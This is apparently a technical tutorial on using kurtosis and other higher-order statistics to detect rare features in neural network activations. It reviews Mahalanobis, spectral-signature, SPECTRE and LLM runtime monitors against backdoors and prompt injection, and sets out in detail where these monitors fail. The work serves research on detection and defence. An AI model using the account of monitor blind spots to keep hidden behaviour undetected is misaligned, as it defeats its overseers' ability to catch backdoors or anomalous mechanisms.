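# Higher-order statistics for finding rare or anomalous structure in neural network representations

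## Mean, covariance and what lies beyond them

Higher-order statistics, such as skewness and kurtosis, summarize data by averaging products of three or more values. The mean uses one value at a time and the covariance uses two. Many methods for monitoring the inside of a neural network use only the mean and covariance, which describe data completely only if the data follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, or its counterpart in many dimensions). A network can also represent things that occur in very few of its inputs, and this rare structure may barely change the mean and covariance. Researchers can look for it with higher-order statistics or with independent component analysis (ICA), a search method that relies on them.

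### Activations as a cloud of points

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. For each input, or for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model, a layer produces a vector of $d$ numbers called an activation. In a large language model, $d$ is in the thousands. If we run $n$ inputs through the network and store one activation for each at a given layer, we get a cloud of $n$ points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in $d$-dimensional space.

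Looking for structure in such clouds is an established way to study networks. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: collect activations on a range of unlabelled inputs, apply an unsupervised method, and hope that structure in the cloud corresponds to structure in the computation. Researchers hope to find features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. They commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation reaches further along that direction when the property is more strongly present. But Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and they cite work showing that, in some models, not every concept is a direction of this kind.

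If $w$ is a vector of length one, $w^{\mathsf T}x$ is how far the activation $x$ extends in the direction $w$. Projecting a cloud of $n$ activations onto $w$ gives $n$ numbers, whose distribution can be drawn as a histogram.

### Second-order statistics

The mean and the covariance of the cloud are

$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\mathsf T}.$$

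The mean $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud. The covariance $\Sigma$ is a $d\times d$ table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is positive when coordinates $j$ and $k$ tend to rise together. The variance along any unit vector $w$ is $w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w$, so the table also gives the spread in directions between the coordinate axes.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the cloud is widest and narrowest. It factors the covariance as

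$$\Sigma=EDE^{\mathsf T},$$

where the columns of $E$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the principal components, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variance along each. The first component is the direction of largest variance, the second is the direction of largest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on.

Whitening uses the same factors to remove all differences of spread. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, breaks it into two steps: rotate the centred cloud so that the principal components become the coordinate axes, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. In one formula,

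$$z=D^{-1/2}E^{\mathsf T}(x-\mu).$$

The whitened cloud has mean zero and the identity matrix $I$ for its covariance, so its variance is 1 in every direction. (This requires that no direction has zero variance to begin with.)

Mahalanobis distance is the length of an activation in these coordinates:

$$D_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}=\lVert z\rVert .$$

Suppose a two-dimensional cloud of points has standard deviation 3 along its first principal component and 1 along its second. A point three units from the centre has an unremarkable Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies along the first component, but a distance of 3 if it lies along the second.

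Rotating a whitened cloud by any orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves its covariance unchanged, since $QIQ^{\mathsf T}=I$, so the covariance contains no information about which rotation to prefer. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) calls whitening "only half ICA" in an appendix because uncorrelated coordinates need not be independent, and the rotation still has to be found.

### Moments, cumulants and kurtosis

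To go further one needs averages of higher powers. Let $X$ be a single random number, such as the projection of an activation onto one direction, and write $\mathbb E$ for the average over its distribution. The moment of order $m$ is $\mathbb E[X^m]$. Cumulants repackage the moments so that each order holds only what the lower orders leave unexplained. The first four are

$$\kappa_1=\mathbb E[X],\quad \kappa_2=\operatorname{Var}(X),\quad \kappa_3=\mathbb E[(X-\kappa_1)^3],\quad \kappa_4=\mathbb E[(X-\kappa_1)^4]-3\operatorname{Var}(X)^2 .$$

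A large fourth central moment may reflect only a large variance. The fourth cumulant $\kappa_4$ removes this contribution by subtracting $3\sigma^4$, the fourth central moment of a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The $m$-th cumulant of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their $m$-th cumulants, and multiplying $X$ by $a$ multiplies $\kappa_m$ by $a^m$. Joint cumulants extend the definition to several coordinates, and the covariance of two coordinates is their second-order joint cumulant.

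Dividing by the right power of the standard deviation makes the third and fourth cumulants independent of scale:

$$\text{skewness}=\frac{\kappa_3}{\sigma^3},\qquad \text{excess kurtosis}=\frac{\kappa_4}{\sigma^4}.$$

Skewness measures lopsidedness and is zero for any symmetric distribution. The lowest possible excess kurtosis is $-2$, which is the value for a fair coin flip. Excess kurtosis is $-1.2$ for a uniform distribution, 0 for a Gaussian, and 3 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially.

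Kurtosis is often described as the weight of a distribution's tails, which is correct for only one of two meanings of "heavy tails", as Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. Kurtosis averages the fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, so it responds to values that lie many standard deviations out. But heavy tails can also mean that the density falls off slowly far from the mean, and in that sense excess kurtosis can have the wrong sign. For example, a uniform distribution with one part in a thousand of Laplace mixed in has a density that falls off more slowly than a Gaussian's, yet its excess kurtosis is about $-1$. A rare feature produces heavy tails in the standard-deviation sense, whether or not the feature's strength has an upper limit.

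### Why the first two cumulants fix a Gaussian

Cumulants are the coefficients in a power series. The logarithm of $\mathbb E[e^{itX}]$, as a function of $t$, expands as

$$\log \mathbb E[e^{itX}]=\kappa_1\,(it)+\frac{\kappa_2}{2}(it)^2+\frac{\kappa_3}{6}(it)^3+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}(it)^4+\cdots$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the left side equals $i\mu t-\tfrac12\sigma^2t^2$, so every cumulant from the third on is zero.

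Forré proves the converse, that a distribution with moments of all orders whose cumulants above order two are all zero must be Gaussian. The cumulants determine the moments, so such a distribution has the same moments as some Gaussian, and Gaussian moments grow slowly enough that no other distribution shares them. The result extends to $d$ dimensions because a cloud is Gaussian if and only if its projection onto every direction is Gaussian. So if a cloud has finite moments and is not Gaussian, its structure beyond the mean and covariance must show up as a non-zero cumulant of order three or above in at least one direction.

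A departure from Gaussianity need not show up at order four. Forré gives the example of a variable that takes the values $-a$, $0$ and $a$ with probabilities $1/6$, $2/3$ and $1/6$. Its skewness and excess kurtosis are both zero, but it is plainly not Gaussian, and the departure appears at order six. Non-zero excess kurtosis is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a distribution to be non-Gaussian.

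The size of higher-order tables is still a practical reason to stop at order two. With $d=1{,}000$, the covariance has about 500,000 distinct entries, and the full table of fourth-order joint cumulants has about 42 billion. Methods that use order four mostly avoid the full table by working with projections onto chosen directions.

### Two clouds with the same covariance

Two white, two-dimensional clouds of points illustrate the difference. Both have mean zero and covariance $I$. The Gaussian cloud has independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the Laplace cloud has independent Laplace coordinates scaled to variance 1. Points of equal density lie on circles in the Gaussian cloud and on diamonds with corners on the axes in the Laplace cloud.

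PCA gives the same answer for both clouds. Each has identity covariance, so every direction has variance 1 and any pair of perpendicular vectors serves equally well as principal components. On a finite sample PCA still returns a pair, but which one depends on chance fluctuations, and for the Laplace cloud the returned pair has no tendency to match the true axes.

For kurtosis, the addition rule for cumulants does the work. If the coordinates of a whitened cloud are independent, with excess kurtosis $k_1,\dots,k_d$, then the excess kurtosis along the unit vector $w$ is

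$$\operatorname{kurt}(w^{\mathsf T}z)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j^4\,k_j .$$

In the Laplace cloud $k_1=k_2=3$, so a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis has excess kurtosis $3(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$.

| Angle to the first axis | Variance, both clouds | Excess kurtosis, Gaussian cloud | Excess kurtosis, Laplace cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 15° | 1 | 0 | 2.625 |
| 30° | 1 | 0 | 1.875 |
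| 45° | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Kurtosis separates the clouds at every angle. It also locates the second cloud's axes, because it peaks only along them. More generally, Forré proves that for independent whitened coordinates, the absolute value of the excess kurtosis is maximal only along the coordinate axes with the largest $|k_j|$, provided that at least one $k_j$ is non-zero. According to *Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise* (2012), a widely used class of ICA algorithms is based on this fact. Rotating the Gaussian cloud doesn't change its distribution, so no statistic could find axes in it.

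Rotating whitened data doesn't change its covariance, but it can change the distribution, so Shlens's description of whitened data as "rotationally symmetric" is wrong for the Laplace cloud. If we rotate the Laplace cloud by 45° and call the new coordinates $u$ and $v$, they are uncorrelated, but the average of $u^2v^2$ is 2.5, compared with 1 for independent coordinates of variance 1. When $u$ is large, $v$ also tends to be large in magnitude but is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the products $uv$ average to zero and the covariance is zero.

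### An unusual direction and an unusual input

The two clouds illustrate a question about a population, which is whether $n$ activations are unusually distributed along some direction. The answer is that direction, perhaps reported with the kurtosis along it. A different question is whether the activation from a single new input belongs to a reference cloud, which is answered with a score for that input.

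Mechanistic anomaly detection is about single inputs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start with a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally. For each new input, a detector must judge whether the same internal mechanisms produced the output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes a harder version, where the aim is to catch anomalous behaviour the first time it arises. The detector then has no past anomalies to learn from and must work from a description of the trusted activations alone.

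An unusual direction in stored activations may be a feature that nobody knew the model had, and someone overseeing the model would rather find it there than learn of it from the model's behaviour. An unusual input may be one that the model answered acceptably but for abnormal reasons, which checking the answer alone would not reveal.

The usual metric for scores on single inputs is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous input higher than a random normal one. For example, 10 anomalous and 100 normal inputs form 1,000 pairs, and if the anomalous input scores higher in 900 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not measure how many false alarms a detector would raise at a given threshold.

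A method that finds unusual directions will not necessarily find anomalous inputs, or the reverse. The Laplace cloud has two unusual directions but no anomalous inputs, because every point comes from the same distribution. An input can also be anomalous without making its direction measurably unusual. If one point at Mahalanobis distance 6 is added to a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud of a million points, it is a clear outlier, since a Gaussian would produce a point that far out only about once in 66 million draws. Yet it raises the excess kurtosis along its own direction by only about 0.001, well within the chance fluctuation of roughly 0.005 for a sample of that size.

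Knowing the directions can still change the score a single input should get. In the Laplace cloud, two points four units from the center, one along an axis and one along the diagonal, have the same Mahalanobis distance, but the density is about ten times lower at the diagonal point.

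## How covariance-based monitors work and what they miss

A covariance-based monitor is a detector that scores activations using only a mean and covariance fitted to reference activations. Some score new inputs, and others score a network's training examples to find any that an attacker planted. A few related designs are only partly covariance-based because they first reduce the activations to a handful of numbers and then fit another model to those.

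### Distance to the nearest class

The standard design comes from image classification. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to recognize inputs unlike a classifier's training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs, and images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. They treat the activations for each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own center $\hat\mu_c$. All classes share one covariance $\hat\Sigma$, computed after subtracting from each activation the mean of its class. The anomaly score of a new activation $x$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest center:

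$$s(x)=\min_c\,(x-\hat\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(x-\hat\mu_c).$$

Lee and colleagues base their argument for this model on the classifier's output. If the activations in each class were Gaussian, with a covariance shared across classes, the probability of each class given the activation would have exactly the form of a softmax, the usual last step of a classifier. They infer that the activations might follow such Gaussians, but the inference is weak because many non-Gaussian distributions lead to the same form.

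They also added two steps. The first shifts the input slightly to reduce its distance before scoring it. The second adds up scores from several layers, using weights that a logistic regression learns from a mixture of normal and anomalous examples, as *Igeood* (2022) describes. In one test, the network had learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the anomalies were photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.939, below the 0.967 of ODIN, an earlier method based on the classifier's confidence. Adding both steps raised it to 0.991, so the method's lead over ODIN did not come from the covariance alone.

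### Why the distance works

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found the shared covariance implausible and asked why the method worked anyway. They used the fact that the squared distance is a sum over principal components,

$$D_M^2(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the centered activation's coordinate along component $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there. Each term averages 1 over the reference data, so a component with almost no variance counts as much as the widest one.

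They then split the 512 components of a CIFAR-10 classifier into the first nine, which hold about 70% of the variance, and the rest. They measured how well each group classified images and detected the house numbers.

| Components used | Classification accuracy | AUROC for detection |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| 1–9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| 10–512 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The narrow components are nearly useless for classification, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, but they account for all of the detector's performance. Anomalous inputs vary slightly more than normal ones along each of these components, and the small excesses add up. For example, if an anomalous input has 20% more variance than normal along each of 503 independent Gaussian components, the expected sum of their squared values, each scaled by its normal variance, rises from 503 to about 604. The standard deviation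 of this sum for normal inputs is about 32, so the anomalous input is about three standard deviations above the normal mean, even though no single component is unusual. An anomaly confined to one direction is harder to detect because normal variation in all the other components can hide its contribution to the sum.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also fitted one Gaussian to the whole dataset, ignoring the classes, and again got 0.939. This result is useful for language models, whose inputs are not sorted into classes.

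### Finding planted training examples

A backdoor makes a network give an attacker's chosen label when an input contains a trigger, such as one colored pixel. The network behaves normally on other inputs. To create a backdoor, the attacker adds a few training examples that carry both the trigger and the wrong label. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) showed that adding 250 such images to 5,000 genuine ones was enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of test images with the trigger.

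The planted examples form a small group among all the examples with the same label. To find them, Tran and colleagues process each label separately:

1. Collect the activations $x_i$ of all training examples with that label and subtract their mean $\mu$.
2. Find the first principal component $v$, also called the top singular vector.
3. Score each example by $\tau_i=\big((x_i-\mu)^{\mathsf T}v\big)^2$.
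4. Remove the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of planted examples, and retrain the network.

This works if the planted group adds enough variance to turn $v$ towards itself. Let $\varepsilon$ be the planted fraction and $\Delta$ the difference between the two groups' means. The gap between the means adds variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along $\Delta$. Tran and colleagues prove that if neither group has variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, then

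$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

is sufficient for a threshold on the scores to separate the groups, with an error below $\varepsilon$ in each. For $\varepsilon=5\%$, the means must be about 11$\sigma$ apart. For $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ they must be about 77$\sigma$ apart. The constant 6 is not tight, but the required gap still grows as the group becomes rarer.

In their experiments, the added variance was easy to measure. Planting mislabelled images raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613 in one class and from 1,017 to 1,884 in another. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, where attacks succeeded every time even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

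The guarantee is weakened by its use of $\sigma^2$, the variance in the widest direction, regardless of where $\Delta$ points. If the planted group differs along a direction with little variance, the top singular vector can align with ordinary variation and miss the group. SPECTRE, a defense from 2021, addresses this by whitening the data first. It projects the activations onto their top $k$ singular vectors, estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with robust estimators that limit the influence of outliers, and uses these estimates to whiten all examples. The clean examples then have variance close to 1 in every direction, so extra variance from the planted ones stands out.

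SPECTRE scores the whitened activations $z_i$ with a quantity called quantum entropy. Following *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), we can write it as

$$\tau_i=\frac{z_i^{\mathsf T}Q\,z_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\tilde\Sigma-I}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert-1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened data and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ is its largest eigenvalue. At $\alpha=0$, $Q$ is the identity and the score is the squared length of $z_i$ divided by the dimension. As $\alpha$ grows, the score depends more and more on the top direction alone, as in the method of Tran and colleagues. Values in between cover several directions with excess variance, which helps when an attacker uses different triggers for different groups of planted examples.

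In SPECTRE's tests on CIFAR-10, a one-pixel backdoor began to work at around 64 planted images per 5,000. The top-singular-vector method failed to remove the backdoor when there were between 64 and 256 planted images, while SPECTRE removed it throughout that range.

SPECTRE needs a robust covariance estimate because whitening with the ordinary covariance of the mixed data would make $\tilde\Sigma$ exactly the identity, erasing the planted group's extra variance. It first reduces the dimension to $k$ because robust estimation in $d$ dimensions needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and these networks had 4,096 dimensions but only 5,000 images per class. The projection may discard the planted direction if $k$ is too small, and heavy-tailed directions in the clean data can distort the covariance estimate if it is too large.

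### Monitors for language models

Someone deploying a language model may have thousands of dimensions to monitor and only a few hundred trusted prompts. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), a monitor by Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, needs 200. It takes the activation $h_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ for the last token of the prompt and computes the change to the next layer, $\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$. It then scores this change by

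$$s_\ell=\left\lVert\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert,$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ hold the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the trusted prompts. This is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which uses the variances and ignores the covariances. Like the full distance, it gives extra weight to low-variance coordinates, where Min and colleagues report that the clearest anomalies lie.

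LCF then treats the 28 to 48 layer scores as a vector and computes a second Mahalanobis distance on it, this time with covariances. LCF gives no answer if this distance exceeds a threshold, set so that about 10% of trusted prompts would exceed it.

Min and colleagues tested LCF on 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor attack. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered prompts on average. They report average miss rates of 4.2% for Llama-3-8B and 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, but each figure excludes one backdoored model in which LCF missed about 77%. Including those models raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. The excluded models also gave backdoor-like answers to clean prompts, so their clean and triggered activations nearly overlapped. LCF also blocked 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts, which would be a high false-positive rate in ordinary use.

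LCF's results on prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document are meant to redirect the model, depended on how much the injected material differed from its surroundings. LCF flagged every injection of ordinary text. For malicious code hidden in a programming task, it flagged 43% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) describes a simpler monitor that keeps only one direction. The monitor finds the first principal component of the activations from 200 safe prompts, measures the angle between each activation and this component, and fits a Gaussian to the angles. A new prompt scores highly if its angle is unusually large or small. The monitor has to check for both because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in three variants of Qwen3.5-0.8B and smaller angles in three variants of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

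The AUROC for distinguishing harmful from ordinary prompts was between 0.937 and 0.964. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the evaluation data. However, the choice of layer changed the AUROC by less than 0.08. Based on the reported precision, a threshold that catches 90% of harmful prompts would also flag about 7% to 13% of ordinary ones. All six models are very small by current standards.

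*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) tracks how the covariance of a model's activations changes as it generates text. It joins the activations of several layers into one long vector per token and computes the eigenvalues of the covariance over a sliding window of recent tokens. It summarizes each window's eigenvalues in 22 numbers, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, and how far the full set is from the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution expected from pure noise. A small recurrent network takes these summaries in order and classifies the text.

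With the best type of recurrent network, the AUROC across seven models ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and from 0.86 to 0.96 for questions from an unfamiliar domain. But the recurrent network was trained on labelled examples of both classes, which gave it an advantage over the simple confidence and distance scores in the comparison. The hallucination test labelled responses as factual when the question matched the passage and as hallucinated when it did not, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize mismatched questions.

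Eigenvalues also omit the directions in which the activations vary. If a model replaced one feature with another of equal strength in a perpendicular direction, all 22 numbers could stay the same.

### A direction whose variance barely changes

SPECTRE and the method of Tran and colleagues both need a rare group to add noticeable variance. Suppose the background has variance 1 along some direction, and a feature present in one activation in 10,000 adds 10 to the projection. The variance rises only to about 1.01. An increase this small is hard to detect in a search by variance, even though the feature shifts the projection by ten standard deviations whenever it is present.

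Robust whitening helps when the background variance differs between directions. Before whitening, a feature direction with variance 1.01 ranks far below a background direction with variance 50. After whitening, it is compared with background directions of variance 1. But whitening doesn't enlarge the extra 1%. In a finite sample, chance alone spreads the estimated variances around 1, and if the feature's excess variance is below a certain threshold, PCA cannot distinguish its direction from noise.

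### One covariance for several clusters

The detector of Lee and colleagues assumes that every class has the same covariance. Suppose that along some direction one class has variance 1 and another, equally common, has variance 9. The detector uses the average, 5, for both. An activation four standard deviations from the center of the tight class then has a distance of only $4/\sqrt5\approx1.8$, while an ordinary member of the wide class, two standard deviations from its center, has a distance of $6/\sqrt5\approx2.7$. The detector therefore rates the ordinary activation as more anomalous.

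Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found this problem in large image classifiers. They set the threshold so that 95% of normal images passed, then measured the share of anomalous images that also passed. On one dataset, this share was 58.2% for a SwinV2 network and 31.3% for a vision transformer that was slightly worse at classification. The spread of activations differed much more between classes in SwinV2 than in the vision transformer. The lengths of SwinV2's activation vectors also had heavy tails, whereas Gaussian vectors in about 1,000 dimensions would nearly all have similar lengths.

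The proposed fix is to divide every activation by its length before fitting and scoring. This lowered the share of anomalies missed with SwinV2 from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the average over 44 models and five datasets from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three models did not improve, two of them vision transformers whose activation lengths were already well-behaved. Even after normalization, the shared covariance fits some classes poorly. The normal images that SwinV2's detector rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 after, whereas a perfect fit would spread them evenly over all 1,000.

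A more direct repair is to fit a separate covariance to each class. This requires defining the classes and having enough data in each. Gaussian mixture models can find clusters without labels, but Müller and Hein report that attempts to add them to already trained networks at this scale have not succeeded. Data is even scarcer for rare features. In a million activations, a feature active on one in 10,000 supplies only 100 examples, far too few to estimate a covariance in thousands of dimensions.

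### Empty regions inside the ellipsoid

Points at equal Mahalanobis distance from the mean form an ellipsoid, and points inside it score lower than points on its surface. A point near the mean therefore gets a low score even if no reference activations lie nearby.

Müller and Hein observed that plain black or single-color images produce small activations, which lie near the center, so a Mahalanobis detector tends to accept them. On 17 simple tests with synthetic images, the detector failed 5, 10 or 14, depending on the model. It failed none after the activations were normalized to the same length, but it then can't detect an anomaly that differs from normal activations only in length.

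Normalization also does nothing about combinations of features that never occur together. Take three coordinates, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose that only four combinations occur, all equally often:

$$(+,+,+),\quad(+,-,-),\quad(-,+,-),\quad(-,-,+).$$

Every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair is uncorrelated, so the covariance is the identity. The combination $(-,-,-)$ never occurs, yet its Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt3$, the same as for the four combinations that do. Its length is also the same, so normalization does not help. Fitting each of the four clusters separately would flag it, if someone had already found them. The product of the three coordinates, a third-order statistic, is always $+1$ in the reference data and is $-1$ for the new point. This artificial example does not show that real activations leave such gaps, but it does show that a mean and covariance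 cannot detect one, even with unlimited data.

### Too few activations

A covariance fitted to a limited sample matches that sample too closely. For $n$ Gaussian activations in $d$ dimensions, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the fitted activations is exactly $d$. For a new activation from the same distribution, the expected value is

$$\frac{d\,(n+1)}{n-d-2},\qquad n>d+2.$$

With $d=2{,}000$ and $n=5{,}000$, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal new input is about 3,340 instead of 2,000, so normal inputs look anomalous compared with the reference data. With $n=20{,}000$, it falls to about 2,220.

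Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated how the number of training points affects detection. They used two Gaussian classes in 2,000 dimensions and outliers shifted by eight standard deviations. With 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, while a method that compares how crowded each point's neighborhood is stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis detector performed almost as well as that method.

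More data is the cleanest remedy. Without it, several fixes can stabilize the estimate, but each changes which anomalies the monitor can detect. A pseudo-inverse handles a covariance matrix that has no ordinary inverse, which *Igeood* notes is often the case for Lee and colleagues' detector, but it gives zero weight to any direction in which the reference data did not vary. With 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,897 directions have zero estimated variance, and an anomaly confined to them would add nothing to the score.

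Shrinkage, which LCF applies to its layer scores, mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\lambda)\hat\Sigma+\lambda\,m\,I,$$

where $m$ is the average variance and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method that Min and colleagues use chooses $\lambda$ from the data. Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible and limits the effect of badly estimated directions, but it raises the smallest variances most in proportion. With $m=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a direction of variance 0.01 gets a new value of 0.109, so its weight in the squared distance falls by a factor of 11. These narrow directions are the ones that carried the detection signal in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. Shrinkage may therefore remove useful signal along with the noise.

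A diagonal covariance needs only $d$ variances, which is why LCF can estimate it from 200 prompts in thousands of dimensions. But it cannot detect points that break the correlation between coordinates. If two coordinates of variance 1 have correlation 0.99, the point $(1,-1)$ is at a full Mahalanobis distance of about 14 but a diagonal distance of only 1.4. Maciejewski and colleagues compared full, shared and diagonal covariances on image benchmarks and found that none was best on all of them. On some, plain Euclidean distance did better than the full Mahalanobis distance.

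## What a rare feature does to variance and to kurtosis

A simple model shows how a rare feature changes each statistic. Suppose the activations are white Gaussian noise, except that one feature occasionally pushes them in a fixed direction:

$$x=z+a\,b\,v .$$

Here $z$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussians, and the unit vector $v$ is the feature's direction. The variable $b$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise. The feature is active with probability $p$, its firing rate, independently of $z$. Its strength $a$ is measured in standard deviations of the background. Directions perpendicular to $v$ contain only noise, so we only need to study the projection $y=v^{\mathsf T}x=g+ab$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian.

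### Deriving the cumulants

Since $g$ and $ab$ are independent, their cumulants add. The Gaussian part contributes 1 to the variance and nothing to the higher cumulants. The rest comes from $b$, whose variance is $p(1-p)$ and whose fourth central moment is

$$p(1-p)^4+(1-p)p^4=p(1-p)\big(1-3p(1-p)\big).$$

Subtracting three times the squared variance gives the fourth cumulant of $b$, and multiplying $b$ by $a$ multiplies its $m$-th cumulant by $a^m$. With the third cumulant worked out in the same way, the cumulants of $y$ are

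$$\begin{aligned}\kappa_2&=1+a^2p(1-p),\\ \kappa_3&=a^3p(1-p)(1-2p),\\ \kappa_4&=a^4p(1-p)\big(1-6p(1-p)\big).\end{aligned}$$

For small $p$ these are close to $1+a^2p$, $a^3p$ and $a^4p$.

The powers of $a$ differ because variance averages squared distances from the mean, while the fourth cumulant depends on fourth powers. An activation ten standard deviations from the mean adds 100 to the sum of squares and 10,000 to the sum of fourth powers, compared with averages of 1 and 3 for a background activation. Rarity reduces both effects by the same factor $p$, so a rare feature needs much less strength to noticeably change the fourth cumulant than to noticeably change the variance. With $p=1/10{,}000$, a feature needs $a=100$ to double the variance, but only $a=10$ to raise the fourth cumulant from 0 to about 1.

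### One activation in 10,000

This example uses $d=4{,}096$, $p=1/10{,}000$, $a=10$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, so about 100 activations contain the feature. The numbers below are calculated from the model, not measured in a trained network. The standard errors for Gaussian data use the large-sample formulas from *Error Estimation for Moments Analysis in Heavy Ion Collision Experiment* (Luo, 2011): $\sqrt{2/n}$ for the variance, $\sqrt{6/n}$ for skewness and $\sqrt{24/n}$ for kurtosis.

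| Statistic along $v$ | Without the feature | With the feature | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 1.010 | 0.0014 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0 | 0.098 | 0.0024 | 40 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 0.98 | 0.0049 | 200 |

The variance rises by 1%, which is about seven standard errors with a million activations, so the rise is detectable if $v$ is known and the background variance is known to be exactly 1. In a real network nobody knows the background variance that precisely, and a 1% difference could have many causes. Excess kurtosis doesn't have this problem because it is zero for a Gaussian of any scale. It does depend on the background being Gaussian, and a heavy-tailed background could mask the feature or be mistaken for it.

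The figure of 200 measures how implausible the result would be without the feature, not how precise the kurtosis estimate is. With the feature present, the estimate's standard error is about 0.10 by Luo's general formula, mainly because the number of firings varies by about 10 from one sample of a million to the next.

If $v$ were known, a histogram would reveal the feature without either statistic. It would show about 100 values near 10, whereas a million Gaussian draws would produce, on average, fewer than one value more than five standard deviations from the mean. Kurtosis is more useful when $v$ is unknown, because one can search for directions where it is large. This is the idea behind projection pursuit, a family of methods that search for informative projections. *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026) notes that directions with large excess kurtosis may indicate clusters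 or outliers that covariance analysis alone does not show.

However, the signal is concentrated around $v$. The excess kurtosis along a unit vector $w$ is roughly $c^4$ times its value along $v$, where $c=w^{\mathsf T}v$ is the overlap between them. This factor is about 0.25 at 45° and about $6\times10^{-8}$ along a typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions, so finding an unknown $v$ takes far more data than testing a known one.

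### The same calculation in a published model

Theorists study this kind of hidden direction with the spiked cumulant model. In the version of Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, the data are white Gaussian noise plus a term $\sqrt{\beta}\,h\,v$, where $h$ is a non-Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. They then whiten the result. The rare-feature model, after subtraction of its mean, has the same form if we set

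$$\beta=a^2p(1-p),\qquad h=\frac{b-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

Whitening divides the projection onto $v$ by $\sqrt{1+\beta}$, so its fourth cumulant becomes

$$\frac{\beta^2\,\kappa_4(h)}{(1+\beta)^2}=\frac{a^4p(1-p)\big(1-6p(1-p)\big)}{\big(1+a^2p(1-p)\big)^2},$$

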